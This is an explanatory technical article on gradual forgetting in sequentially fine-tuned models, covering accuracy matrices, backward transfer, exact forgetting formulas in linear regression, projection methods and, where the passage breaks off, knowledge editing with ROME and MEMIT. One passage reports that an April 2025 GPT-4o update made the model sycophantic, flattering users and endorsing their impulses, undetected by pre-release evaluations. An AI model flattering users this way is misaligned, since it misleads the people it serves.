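# Knowledge leakage in sequential fine-tuning

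## Fine-tuning in sequence and the basic measures of forgetting

Knowledge leakage in sequential fine-tuning is the gradual loss of a machine-learning model's earlier abilities as developers repeatedly train it on new material. Suppose a language model answers school chemistry questions well, and its developers then train it on legal documents, customer service and a new programming language in turn. After each round it may miss a few more chemistry questions, even though nobody trained it to get them wrong. The study of such training sequences is called continual learning, and researchers have worked on this loss since the late 1980s.

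Forgetting is the broad term for any drop in performance on earlier material after later training, whatever the cause. The most common name for it is catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference, which many authors now use even when the loss is not catastrophic. Others write of gradual forgetting or erosion. Knowledge leakage is forgetting that builds up over many updates, where an update is one round of training that starts from the weights the previous round produced. Collapse is the loss of most of the earlier performance at once, sometimes in a single update.

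In knowledge leakage, the model's answers get worse and nobody gains any information. This is unrelated to the privacy problem that security researchers call leakage, in which an outsider extracts private training data, such as a phone number, from a model.

### Weights, gradient steps and ways of fine-tuning

A neural network turns an input into an output by a very long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and a large language model has billions of them. To train it, developers choose a loss, a single number that is high when the model's outputs on some examples are bad. A computer then works out the gradient: for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A gradient step moves every weight a small distance the other way. With $\theta$ for all the weights together, $g$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for a small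 step size,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g .$$

Training repeats this step many thousands of times on new batches of examples. A language model first goes through pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is any further training of a model that already works, usually on much less data.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the data are prompts paired with answers, and training pushes up the probability that the model gives to those answers. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, write the loss as

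$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \theta),$$

where $x_i$ is one of $N$ prompts and $y_i$ the answer to reproduce. The loss is large when the model gives the desired answer a low probability.

Reinforcement learning does not need ready-made answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure used for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Training is on-policy when the current model writes the responses it learns from.

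In distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns, instead of learning from written answers. The usual measure of the mismatch between two distributions $p$ and $q$ is the KL divergence, $\sum p \log (p/q)$, which is zero when they agree and larger the further $q$ is from $p$. In continual learning, the teacher is often an earlier version of the same model. Wolfe explains in *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs* that developers can add a distillation term to the loss on the new data to keep the model close to its earlier behaviour.

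LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which works with any of these kinds of training, keeps the original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$. The layer then computes with $W + BA$. For a matrix of 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 16 means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The model can still forget even though $W$ never changes, because its answers depend on the sum, and even a small $BA$ can change old answers. Removing $BA$ restores the old model exactly, but it also removes whatever the model learned through $BA$.

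### Why developers update instead of starting over

A developer who wants to add something to a model could pool the old and new data and train from scratch. Wolfe describes such joint training as the ceiling that continual methods try to match, but Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning*, call retraining for every addition prohibitive. *TiC-LM* (2025), a benchmark for updating language models on successive months of web text, compared a series of models retrained from scratch every two years with a single model that was repeatedly updated. With a suitable schedule of step sizes and some replay (old data mixed into the new training), the updated model came close to the retrained series at predicting text from all the months, using 2.6 times less compute.

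Sometimes developers cannot keep or obtain the old data. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studies models at the engineering company Bosch that had to handle 25 product configurations over five years. The machines generate too much sensor data for the company to keep it all and retrain repeatedly, but the older configurations remain in production, so a model that forgets them costs the company money. For almost all open-weight language models (models whose weights anyone can download), the pretraining text is closed, as *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) points out, so outsiders who fine-tune these models cannot mix the original data back in.

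The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* reports that developers usually keep a model's weights fixed while people use it and change them in discrete, controlled phases. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year. These may not have been updates in the strict sense of further training the previous version, since OpenAI describes its post-training as starting from a pretrained base model. Cursor, which makes a code editor, is a clearer case. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that they can release a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours, each time adjusting the weights based on how users responded to the current version.

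### How new training disturbs old skills

Meng and colleagues write one step of such a sequence as

$$\theta_t = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_t}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big], \qquad \text{starting from } \theta_{t-1}.$$

Fine-tuning on the current task starts from the previous weights and searches for those that give the lowest average loss on the task's data $D_t$. The loss doesn't include earlier tasks, so they affect the result only through the starting point, and every gradient step moves the weights away from it. Joint training minimises the sum of the losses on all tasks, so a change that ruins performance on an old task increases the total loss.

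Whether a given step does damage depends on the angle between two gradients. Let $g_{\text{old}}$ be the gradient of the loss on an old task and $g_{\text{new}}$ the gradient on the new one. For a small step,

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{new}}) \approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta) - \eta\, \langle g_{\text{old}}, g_{\text{new}} \rangle .$$

A training step on the new task also improves the old task if the inner product of their gradients is positive. If it is negative, the two tasks need conflicting changes to the same weights, and the old loss rises. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduces a training method based on this test. The method keeps a few examples of each old task and adjusts any step that would raise the loss on them.

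The approximation holds for one small step but is less reliable over many. A model that has just learned a task sits near a minimum of that task's loss, where $g_{\text{old}}$ is almost zero, so the first steps on a new task barely raise the old loss. As the model moves away from that minimum, $g_{\text{old}}$ grows, and each further step can raise the old loss more.

### The addition facts of 1989

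Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen brought the problem to wide attention in 1989 with a neural network trained on addition. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, describes the experiment. The network first learned the 17 "ones" facts, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it answered them all correctly. Then it learned the 17 "twos" facts. Within one to five rounds of training on the twos, accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round it was zero.

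The speed of the forgetting surprised people. Psychologists had long known that new learning disturbs old memories in humans. In a 1959 experiment, Barnes and Underwood had volunteers learn pairs of nonsense syllables and adjectives ("dax" with "regal") and then relearn the same syllables with different adjectives. The volunteers forgot the first list gradually. McCloskey and Cohen also simulated this experiment, and their network had forgotten nearly all of the first list at a stage where the volunteers still got about half of it right. The network learned both lists when trained on them together, so it forgot because of the order of training rather than a lack of capacity.

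Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned items in a range of networks that he put through standard memory tests. He also found a less discussed fault. As learning went on, the networks did not steadily improve at telling studied items from unstudied ones, and in some cases they got worse.

Under the strict early tests, an old pattern counted as forgotten unless every output unit came within 0.5 of its target. Some networks that failed these tests outright relearned the old patterns very quickly, which suggests that a model may lose access to knowledge it still holds. However, French notes that later work also found more severe losses.

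These tiny networks started from random weights, whereas modern models start from pretrained ones, which reduces forgetting. French's review cites a 1993 result by McRae and Hetherington in which pretraining on random samples from a well-structured domain eliminated catastrophic interference. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) summarizes more recent studies of language models as showing that pretraining reduces forgetting but does not eliminate it. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports low to moderate forgetting under current training practices. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* finds that catastrophic loss of general abilities is not the main failure when pretraining continues on fresh web text. Fresh web text overlaps heavily with the old, and this may be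 part of the reason, since the overlap acts as unplanned replay.

A small loss from one stage of fine-tuning can grow over many stages. *When Large Multimodal Models Confront Evolving Knowledge* (2025) follows LLaVA-v1.5, a model that handles images and text, through a series of fine-tunings on successive portions of new knowledge. Scores on a given portion generally fell as the number of later fine-tunings grew, both when all the weights were updated and when LoRA was used. Large losses can also occur after only two stages. In *Towards Continual Learning* (2026), which trains the language model Qwen3-8B on pairs of tasks in turn, one self-distillation method lost 20 points on financial questions after a second stage on science, while the paper's own method lost none.

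### Stability and plasticity

The stability–plasticity problem is the difficulty of keeping a model's old skills (stability) while preserving its capacity to learn new ones (plasticity). Stopping training would prevent forgetting, but the model would then learn nothing new. French describes the problem as designing a system that is sensitive to new input without being radically disrupted by it.

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, proposed a way to measure failures of plasticity, which they call intransigence. They train a reference model on all the data up to and including task $k$, note its accuracy $a_k^*$ on that task, and subtract the accuracy of the model that learned the tasks in sequence:

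$$I_k = a_k^* - a_{k,k}.$$

Positive intransigence means that learning in sequence left the model worse at the new task than it could have been. The usual way to protect old skills is to penalise changes to the weights that matter for them. A heavier penalty reduces forgetting but increases intransigence. If adjusting the penalty never improves one without worsening the other, Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that either the model's capacity is full or the method uses it poorly. Low forgetting is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the model learned.

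### The accuracy matrix and two ways to read it

Most measures of forgetting start from a table that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced in 2017. Each row holds the model's scores on every task after one update, so the entry $R_{t,i}$ is the score on task $i$ after update $t$. The made-up example below has three updates, each teaching one task, and the scores are percentages of correct answers.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
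|---|---|---|---|
| After update 1 | 80 | | |
| After update 2 | 83 | 85 | |
| After update 3 | 71 | 82 | 90 |

A row shows what one version of the model can do, and a column shows the fate of one task. (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also fill in the upper right corner, with scores on tasks not yet taught, to see whether old lessons help with future ones.)

The crudest summary is average accuracy, the mean of the current row, which goes from 80 to 84 to 81. By this measure, the final model looks slightly better than the first because its high score on the newest task offsets a nine-point drop on task 1.

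Backward transfer, also from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, leaves the newest task out. For each earlier task it takes the final score minus the score right after that task's own update, and averages over the $T-1$ earlier tasks:

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\big(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\big) = \frac{(71-80)+(82-85)}{2} = -6 .$$

Negative values mean loss. The forgetting measure of Chaudhry and colleagues has the opposite sign and another point of comparison, the best score the model ever had on the task before the last update:

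$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{t<T} R_{t,i} - R_{T,i}\Big) = \frac{(83-71)+(85-82)}{2} = 7.5 .$$

The two figures differ because update 2, which taught task 2, also raised accuracy on task 1 from 80 to 83. Update 3 then lowered it to 71. Backward transfer compares only the first and last values in the column, so it leaves out the three points gained and then lost. The forgetting measure counts them, and averaged over the two tasks they account for the difference of 1.5. Chaudhry and colleagues give the example of a task whose accuracy runs 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5. Forgetting is 0.3, while the older measure gives a loss of 0.2.

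Their choice of the maximum is reasonable if the question is how far the current model falls short of the best earlier version. Unlike backward transfer, however, it tends to overstate forgetting in long sequences, because test scores are noisy and the highest of many noisy scores is usually above the true level. If a skill never changes and is measured after each of fifty updates with random errors of about one point, the best of the first 49 scores will be a little over two points above the true level on average, so the formula will report about two points of forgetting where there was none.

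Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a network on 20 tasks in turn, each consisting of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. With a single pass through each task's data, backward transfer was −8 points and final average accuracy was 53%. With five passes per task, backward transfer fell to −40 points and accuracy to 43%. When the same network was trained on shuffled data from all the tasks, increasing the number of passes from one to five instead raised accuracy from 83% to 89%.

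Both measures take the model's current state only from the last row of the matrix, and both average over tasks. A skill that falls from 80 to 60 and recovers to 80 therefore shows no forgetting, even if the version at 60 was the one in use. Ma, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, found losses during training that did not appear in final scores. They also found methods that improved average retention but did worse on some old tasks in exchange for doing better on others. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato already give a remedy for the first problem, which is to test more often, so that the matrix has more rows than tasks and each column gives a curve of one task's score over training. Reading each column separately addresses the second. Even within a single entry, answers gained offset answers lost, so some researchers count the individual answers that change between correct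 and incorrect.

A harder problem arises when the table has no column for a skill or behaviour that changes. A language model's pretrained skills belong to none of the fine-tuning tasks, so measuring their loss requires adding general tests and a row for the model before the first update. Evaluators also can't add a column for a behaviour they haven't thought of. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, or prone to flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's pre-release evaluations had generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on deployment tracked sycophancy.

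### How small losses add up

Suppose each update keeps 98% of some skill and nothing ever restores the rest. After $n$ updates the share left is $0.98^n$. Ten updates leave 82%, thirty-five leave just under half, and fifty leave

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36,$$

or about 36%.

This is an illustration, and real curves need not be exponential. The formula assumes that every update removes the same fraction of the remaining skill, which is unlikely when the updates cover subjects as different as French poetry and tax law. Losses may level off once the fragile part of a skill has gone, or there may be no loss for many updates and then a sudden one. A later task that resembles the old one can also restore some of the skill. Small changes to the assumption matter too. If each update removed 2% of the original skill instead of 2% of what remained, none would be left after fifty updates.

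Despite these doubts, a loss too small to notice in one update can be large after many. On a test with 1,000 questions, a model that scores 80% has a sampling error of about 1.3 points. A 2% loss of skill would lower its score by 1.6 points, which is hard to tell from chance. Jackson and colleagues run every new version of Cursor's model through test suites to catch significant regressions before release, and they describe no slow loss of this kind. But if each version were compared only with its predecessor, all fifty updates in the example could pass. At one update every five hours, that would take less than eleven days. Comparing the newest version with a fixed older one would show the whole 64% loss.

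## Exact formulas for forgetting in linear models

The last illustration assumed a 2% loss per update. For a linear model, the loss on every old task after every update follows algebraically from the data. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) derived this loss in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* for the simplest kind of sequential training, with no replay and no penalty on changing the weights.

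Evron and colleagues study a model that predicts a number from an input $x$, a list of $d$ measurements, by multiplying each measurement by a weight and adding the results: $f(x) = w \cdot x$. A task consists of a matrix $X$, whose rows are inputs, and a list $y$ of correct answers. Each task has fewer independent examples than the model has weights, so infinitely many settings of the weights fit it perfectly. As a motivating example, they suggest a pedestrian detector for cars, whose makers train it in one country until it works well there, then train it again in the next country without the earlier data.

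### Fitting a task as a projection

Training starts from $w_0 = 0$ and runs on each task until the error is zero. Every gradient is a combination of the current task's inputs, so training moves the weights only along those inputs and leaves all perpendicular directions alone. It therefore ends at the solution nearest to its starting point:

$$w_t = w_{t-1} + X_t^{+}\,(y_t - X_t w_{t-1}).$$

The term in brackets is the errors that the old weights make on the new task. Multiplying these errors by $X_t^{+}$, the pseudoinverse of $X_t$, gives the smallest weight change that removes them.

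The next step needs an assumption: some $w^\star$ fits all the tasks at once, so that $y_t = X_t w^\star$ for every $t$. Substitute this into the update rule, subtract $w^\star$ from both sides, and write $e_t = w_t - w^\star$ for the remaining error in the weights. With $I$ for the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged, the result is

$$e_t = (I - X_t^{+}X_t)\,e_{t-1} = P_t\, e_{t-1}.$$

The matrix $P_t$ is a projection. It deletes the part of the error that task $t$'s inputs can detect and keeps the rest. Since $e_0 = -w^\star$, the error after $k$ tasks is $e_k = -P_k \cdots P_1 w^\star$. The squared error on an earlier task $i$ is then $\|X_i e_k\|^2$, and its average over all the tasks so far is

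$$F(k) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \big\| X_i\, P_k \cdots P_1\, w^\star \big\|^2 .$$

All of it is forgetting, because the error on each task was zero when that task's own training ended.

A projection never makes a vector longer, so the weights never move further from $w^\star$. In this model, forgetting therefore happens while the weights approach a perfect solution. The remaining error vector gets shorter, but its direction also changes, and it can turn towards a direction in which error raises the loss on an old task.

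### Two tasks at an angle

The smallest case has two weights and two tasks, each with one example. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ have length one and an angle $\theta$ between them. After the first task, the remaining error is the part of the target not yet learned, which is perpendicular to $x_1$ and has length $b$.

The second task deletes the component of this error along $x_2$ and leaves a vector perpendicular to $x_2$, of length $b\cos\theta$. That vector is no longer perpendicular to $x_1$. Its component along $x_1$ is $b\cos\theta\sin\theta$, so the loss on the first task has gone from zero to

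$$b^2 \sin^2\theta \cos^2\theta .$$

If training alternates between the two tasks, each further step multiplies the length of the error by $\cos\theta$. After $k$ steps, ending on the second task, the loss on the first is $b^2 (\cos^2\theta)^{k-1} \sin^2\theta$.

| Angle between the tasks | Loss on task 1 after learning each once | After ten alternations ($k = 20$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | $0.029\,b^2$ | $0.017\,b^2$ |
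| 45° | $0.25\,b^2$ | $0.000001\,b^2$ |
| 80° | $0.029\,b^2$ | about $10^{-29}\,b^2$ |

The first-round losses at 10° and 80° are equal, but they are small for different reasons. At 80°, training on the second task removes 97% of the squared error, so little remains to affect the first task. At 10°, it removes only 3%, but only 3% of what remains counts toward the first task's loss. The loss is highest at 45°, where half of the squared error remains and half of that counts toward the first task's loss.

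Repetition makes the worst angle smaller because nearly parallel tasks add little new information at each step. At 10°, 97% of the squared error remains after each step, compared with half at 45° and 3% at 80°. The worst angle after $k$ steps satisfies $\sin^2\theta = 1/k$, which gives 45° for two steps, 13° for twenty and 4° for two hundred. At 10°, the squared distance from the joint solution is still $0.56\,b^2$ after ten alternations, even though the loss on the first task is only $0.017\,b^2$. The model therefore does fairly well on both tasks with weights that are far from those joint training would find.

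Tasks with many examples have several such angles between them, called principal angles. Evron and colleagues prove that learning a second task causes no forgetting of the first, whatever the correct answers are, exactly when every principal angle is 0° or 90°. They note that this fits an experiment by Ramasesh and colleagues, in which neural networks forgot little when two tasks were either very similar or very different. An earlier analysis by Doan and colleagues implied that more similar tasks carry a higher risk of forgetting. Evron and colleagues attribute this implication to a loose bound, though similar tasks lead to the most forgetting after many repetitions.

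### The order of the tasks

With more than two tasks, their order can determine whether forgetting is slight or almost total. Suppose 100 tasks follow the first, all compatible with one another and with the first, and each has its input rotated another 0.9° in the same direction. Each new task shortens the remaining error by only about 0.01% but rotates it by 0.9°. The loss on the first task is $0.00025\,b^2$ after one further task and $0.024\,b^2$ after ten. After a hundred, the error has rotated by 90° and the loss is $0.98\,b^2$, although no single update increased it by much.

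Evron and colleagues use the same idea to make the average forgetting over all tasks large. In their sequence, neighbouring tasks are similar, so the error hardly shrinks, and most tasks are close to the first and almost at right angles to the last. They scale the problem so that forgetting cannot exceed 1, and this sequence's forgetting is at least 1 minus a constant times $1/\sqrt{k}$. They call an ordering catastrophic if its worst-case forgetting does not go to zero as training continues.

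A fixed cycle of tasks is safe in this sense. For $T \ge 3$ tasks and more than $T$ rounds, they prove that the worst-case forgetting is at least $T^2/(24ek)$, with $e \approx 2.718$. It is at most $T^2/\sqrt{k}$, and also at most $T^2(d - r_{\max})/(2k)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest number of independent examples in any task. The gap between the lower and upper bounds is wide. With ten tasks and 10,000 updates, for example, the first upper bound is 1, which is too loose to be informative. Kong and colleagues later proved a bound that grows as $T^3/k$ and does not depend on $d$. *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method* (Yu and Diakonikolas, 2026) gives exact rates for tasks of one example each. Its simpler bounds depend on how strongly the inputs correlate, and a single cycle is enough if all the inputs are at right angles. The method is named after Stefan Kaczmarz,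 who in 1937 proposed using this procedure to solve systems of equations, one equation at a time.

For tasks in random order, Pythagoras' theorem suggests how large the loss should be. Each projection reduces the squared error by at least the loss on the new task just before the model learned it. These reductions total at most $\|w^\star\|^2$, so over $k$ updates the average loss on the next task is at most $\|w^\star\|^2/k$. Because the order is random, the next task is a fair sample of all tasks, so this average also indicates the loss across all of them. But it covers every version of the model, and the latest version, which is the one people use, could be unusually bad.

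Closing this gap took four years. Evron and colleagues proved a bound of $9(d - r_{\text{avg}})/k$, where $r_{\text{avg}}$ is the average number of independent examples per task. For a model with a million weights and small tasks, this bound is uninformative until about nine million updates. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) removed the dependence on $d$ and proved a rate of $1/k^{1/4}$ by showing that fitting a task to convergence amounts to one gradient step on a modified loss. The paper also covers random orders in which no task repeats, so shuffling alone can prevent catastrophic forgetting in a long enough sequence. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Attia, Schliserman and colleagues, 2025) improved the rate to $1/\sqrt{k}$. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step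 Size* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) improved it to slightly better than $1/k^{3/4}$.

Two months later, the same pair published the full $1/k$ in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (2026). Gemini suggested the approach, citing a theorem that did not exist, and ChatGPT then supplied a proof. Apart from the constant, no general bound can do better. Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, proved the same rate in a simpler way, with expected forgetting of at most

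$$\frac{10\,R^2\,\|w^\star\|^2}{k},$$

where $R$ bounds the size of the tasks' data matrices and the loss is half the squared error. A model with all its weights at zero has a loss of at most $\tfrac12 R^2\|w^\star\|^2$. The bound therefore says something after 20 tasks, and after 1,000 it limits forgetting to 2% of that starting level.

*Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025) had already reached the optimal rate for a learner that only partly fits each task. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) constructs tasks for which choosing the order greedily leaves an average loss of at least $1/8 - 1/(4d)$ after the last task, however many tasks there are.

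Developers don't shuffle their updates either. Successive updates to one product may well be similar and drift in some direction as a company's customers or its programming tools change. This pattern is closer to the turning sequence than to a random one, so the reassuring bounds may not apply.

### When no single solution fits every task

The bounds on forgetting also depend on the existence of $w^\star$. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable for models with far more weights than data, but point out that it excludes cases where forgetting is *beneficial* because a new task contradicts an old one. In the simplest contradiction, the model has a single weight that must be $+1$ to fit task A and $-1$ to fit task B. Alternating between the tasks never helps, because every round of B returns the squared error on A to 4.

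Some results do not require $w^\star$, but they have other limitations. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues mention studies that allow noise in the correct answers but restrict the inputs. Schliserman and Koren's general theorem covers data that no single solution fits, but with a fixed step size its bound includes a term that more training does not shrink. *PMF-CL* (2026) proposes a learning method for conflicting tasks and analyses it in linear regression.

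Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, takes a more direct route, which needs a solution for each task but not a common one. A fixed network turns each input $x$ into a list of features $\phi(x)$, and only a final linear layer with weights $w$ is trainable. Let $w_A$ fit task A. Apart from noise that no weights could predict, the loss on A is half the mean squared difference between the predictions of $w$ and those of $w_A$:

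$$L_A(w) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(x)\cdot(w - w_A))^2\big] = \tfrac12\,(w - w_A)^\top \Sigma_A\,(w - w_A), \qquad \Sigma_A = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x)\phi(x)^\top\big].$$

The matrix $\Sigma_A$ records which directions task A's features occupy, and how strongly. The loss is zero at $w_A$. If training on B then moves the weights by $\Delta$, the forgetting of A is

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top \Sigma_A\, \Delta .$$

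The formula is exact as long as the features stay fixed. For the two tasks at an angle, it gives $\tfrac12 b^2\sin^2\theta\cos^2\theta$, which is the earlier result with the conventional factor of one half. Störk compared the formula with measured forgetting on 160 random pairs of tasks, and the two agreed to within rounding error. This checks the code more than the theory, since the formula is an identity.

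Forgetting is zero exactly when $\Sigma_A\Delta = 0$, that is, when the update moves the weights only in directions that task A's features never use. Orthogonal projection methods such as Orthogonal Gradient Descent and Gradient Projection Memory are based on this principle. They store the directions that old tasks use and remove each new gradient's component along them. Full projection blocks all movement along these directions, including movement that would help, whereas Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method changes a gradient only when it would raise an old task's loss.

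Projection lowers accuracy when tasks are similar. Störk trained on handwritten digits at five rotations in turn. Plain sequential training ended with 71.4% average accuracy and clear forgetting. Projection removed the forgetting but ended at 68.4%, because training on later rotations could not adjust features they shared with the earlier ones. A variant that projects only when tasks are dissimilar reached 77.1%, and replay of stored examples reached 79.5%. On five dissimilar pairs of digits, by contrast, projection cut average forgetting from 4.0 to 0.3 points and gave better accuracy than plain training.

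Projection also eventually runs out of free directions. If each task occupies $r$ new directions out of $d$, projection can protect about $d/r$ tasks. In Störk's simulations, the error stayed at zero up to that number of tasks and then rose.

When two tasks use the same direction and disagree about it, no method can satisfy both with one set of weights. Störk calls the smallest total loss that remains the distortion floor, and proves that it is at least

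$$\tfrac14\,\sigma_u\,\delta^2,$$

where $\delta$ is the disagreement along the shared direction and $\sigma_u$ grows with how strongly both tasks use it. In the example of $+1$ and $-1$, training on A and then B leaves A with a loss of 2 and B with none. The best compromise is a weight of zero, with a loss of $\tfrac12$ on each task and 1 in total. (The formula guarantees only $\tfrac12$ here, so it can be loose.) Projection merely moves the cost. In one simulated conflict, plain training raised the loss on A by 13.94, while projection kept A intact and left B with a loss of 13.94.

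For a language model that continued pretraining on four kinds of text in turn, Störk puts the unavoidable forgetting from such conflicts at no more than 0.005 per token, measured in the model's usual prediction loss. The observed forgetting was 0.16 to 0.40, so at least 97% of it was avoidable in principle. This fits other signs that conflicts between tasks in language models are weak, but it doesn't identify a practical method for avoiding the forgetting.

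### Networks whose features move

Ordinary fine-tuning changes the features too, so $\Sigma_A$ is out of date almost as soon as training on B begins. Störk replaces it with an average of the curvature of A's loss (how sharply the loss bends as the weights change) along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. Points near the old weights count most in this average, and a point's share falls steadily to zero at the new ones. With $\bar H$ for the average, the forgetting of A is

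$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top \bar H\, \Delta .$$

The formula holds for any smooth loss if the model was at a minimum for task A before the update. Predictions using the averaged curvature had a correlation of 1.00 with measured forgetting at every depth tested. With the old, fixed curvature, the correlation was 0.93 to 0.95 in shallow networks but only about 0.2 to 0.4 in deeper ones.

The perfect score is unsurprising because the formula is Taylor's theorem with its exact remainder, which has to hold. Using it requires the finished update and a way to evaluate task A's loss along the line, which are enough to measure the forgetting directly. The formula can therefore explain where the forgetting came from, but it doesn't predict it before training. Another version in the same paper doesn't involve weights. If the model had learned A's answers perfectly, then under the loss that language models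 use, forgetting equals the average KL divergence between the old and new predictions on A's data.

Projection is also less effective when features move during training. In a simulation where the features rotated slowly, a method that stored each task's directions only once repeatedly counted rotated copies as new directions. The protected set grew until it filled all 60 dimensions and the model could learn nothing more. Re-estimating the directions during training kept the set at about four. Outdated directions may be one reason orthogonal LoRA updates do not reliably help language models.

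*Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2026) extends the projection picture to deep networks in which scaling all the weights by a factor scales the output by a fixed power of that factor. It shows that training these networks with very weak regularization also approaches a sequence of projections, although the set of solutions to each task is now curved instead of flat. For regression, this result requires only that each task has a solution, even if the tasks have no solution in common.

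### How drift accumulates

The quadratic formula also gives the damage from many small updates. Let $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_n$ be the updates after task A, so that the total drift is their sum $\Delta$. Multiplying out gives

$$\tfrac12\Delta^\top\Sigma_A\Delta = \sum_{i} \tfrac12\,\Delta_i^\top\Sigma_A\Delta_i \;+\; \sum_{i<j} \Delta_i^\top\Sigma_A\Delta_j .$$

The first sum is the damage each update would do alone. The second depends on whether the updates change the model's predictions on task A in the same direction. Suppose each of $n$ updates would do damage $c$ alone. If the updates are uncorrelated, the second sum is zero on average and the expected damage is $nc$. If they are identical, the drift is $n$ times one update, and since damage grows with the square of the drift, the total is $n^2c$.

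If 100 updates would each raise the old loss by 0.0001 alone, together they raise it by 0.01 on average when they are uncorrelated and by 1 when they are aligned. The hundredth aligned update is no larger than the first but does 199 times as much damage, because it starts from weights that have already moved. The turning sequence of tasks showed the same pattern at the start, when ten times as many tasks did about a hundred times as much damage.

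Störk derives a case in which forgetting grows linearly with the number of steps, because a projection method protects slightly wrong directions and lets some random gradient noise into the directions it should protect. Quadratic growth can't continue indefinitely in the model of Evron and colleagues, because the weights never get further from $w^\star$ than they were at the start, which limits the loss on every old task. This limit no longer holds if the tasks have no common solution.

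Real updates probably lie between the two extremes. If every pair has correlation $\rho$ in the same sense, the expected damage is $nc\,(1 + (n-1)\rho)$. A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice between any two updates, yet it roughly doubles the expected damage after 100 updates and multiplies it by about eleven after 1,000.

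## Slow loss and collapse when thousands of facts are edited

Knowledge editing is a good place to look for the linear model's behaviour in a real language model. An editor is a program that overwrites one fact in the weights, such as who holds an office, by solving a small linear problem inside the network. Each edit takes seconds, so researchers can make thousands in a row and watch the damage build up.

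### How ROME and MEMIT rewrite a fact

Two of the best-known editing methods, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) and MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer), appeared in 2022. Both assume that a language model stores much of its factual knowledge in its feed-forward blocks. Each block has two weight matrices. The first turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the key, and the second turns the key into another list, the value, which carries information about the subject.

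*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. To change how the model completes "The president of the United States is", the editor takes the key $k$ at the last word of the subject, "States". It then uses gradient descent to find a value $v$ that would make the model produce the new answer. Finally, it changes the second matrix $W$ so that $W$ maps $k$ to $v$.

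Many changes to $W$ would do this. ROME works on a single layer and takes the change that disturbs the layer's outputs on ordinary text the least:

$$\Delta = (v - Wk)\,\frac{k^\top C^{-1}}{k^\top C^{-1} k}.$$

The matrix $C$ is the sum of $kk^\top$ over keys collected from ordinary text. It records which directions those keys occupy, much as $\Sigma_A$ does in Störk's formula for forgetting. Substituting $\Delta$ into the total squared disturbance on these keys gives

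$$\frac{\|v - Wk\|^2}{k^\top C^{-1}k}.$$

An edit is therefore nearly harmless if the layer's output was already close to the target, or if the key lies in a direction that ordinary text rarely uses. But $C$ contains no keys from earlier edits, so the formula does not protect those edits.

MEMIT spreads the change over several layers. It also minimises the error on the new fact together with the disturbance to old ones, so the model may learn the new fact imperfectly. It can insert thousands of facts in one calculation, although the experiments below mostly make edits one at a time.

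### Two phases of forgetting

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) tested how two older models, GPT2-XL (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion), change as edits accumulate. The facts came from CounterFact, a set of 21,919 deliberately false statements, such as a wrong ending for "Porto is a twin city of". They drew four random sets of 1,000 facts for ROME and one set of 2,000 for MEMIT. No subject appeared twice in a set, so no edit contradicted another.

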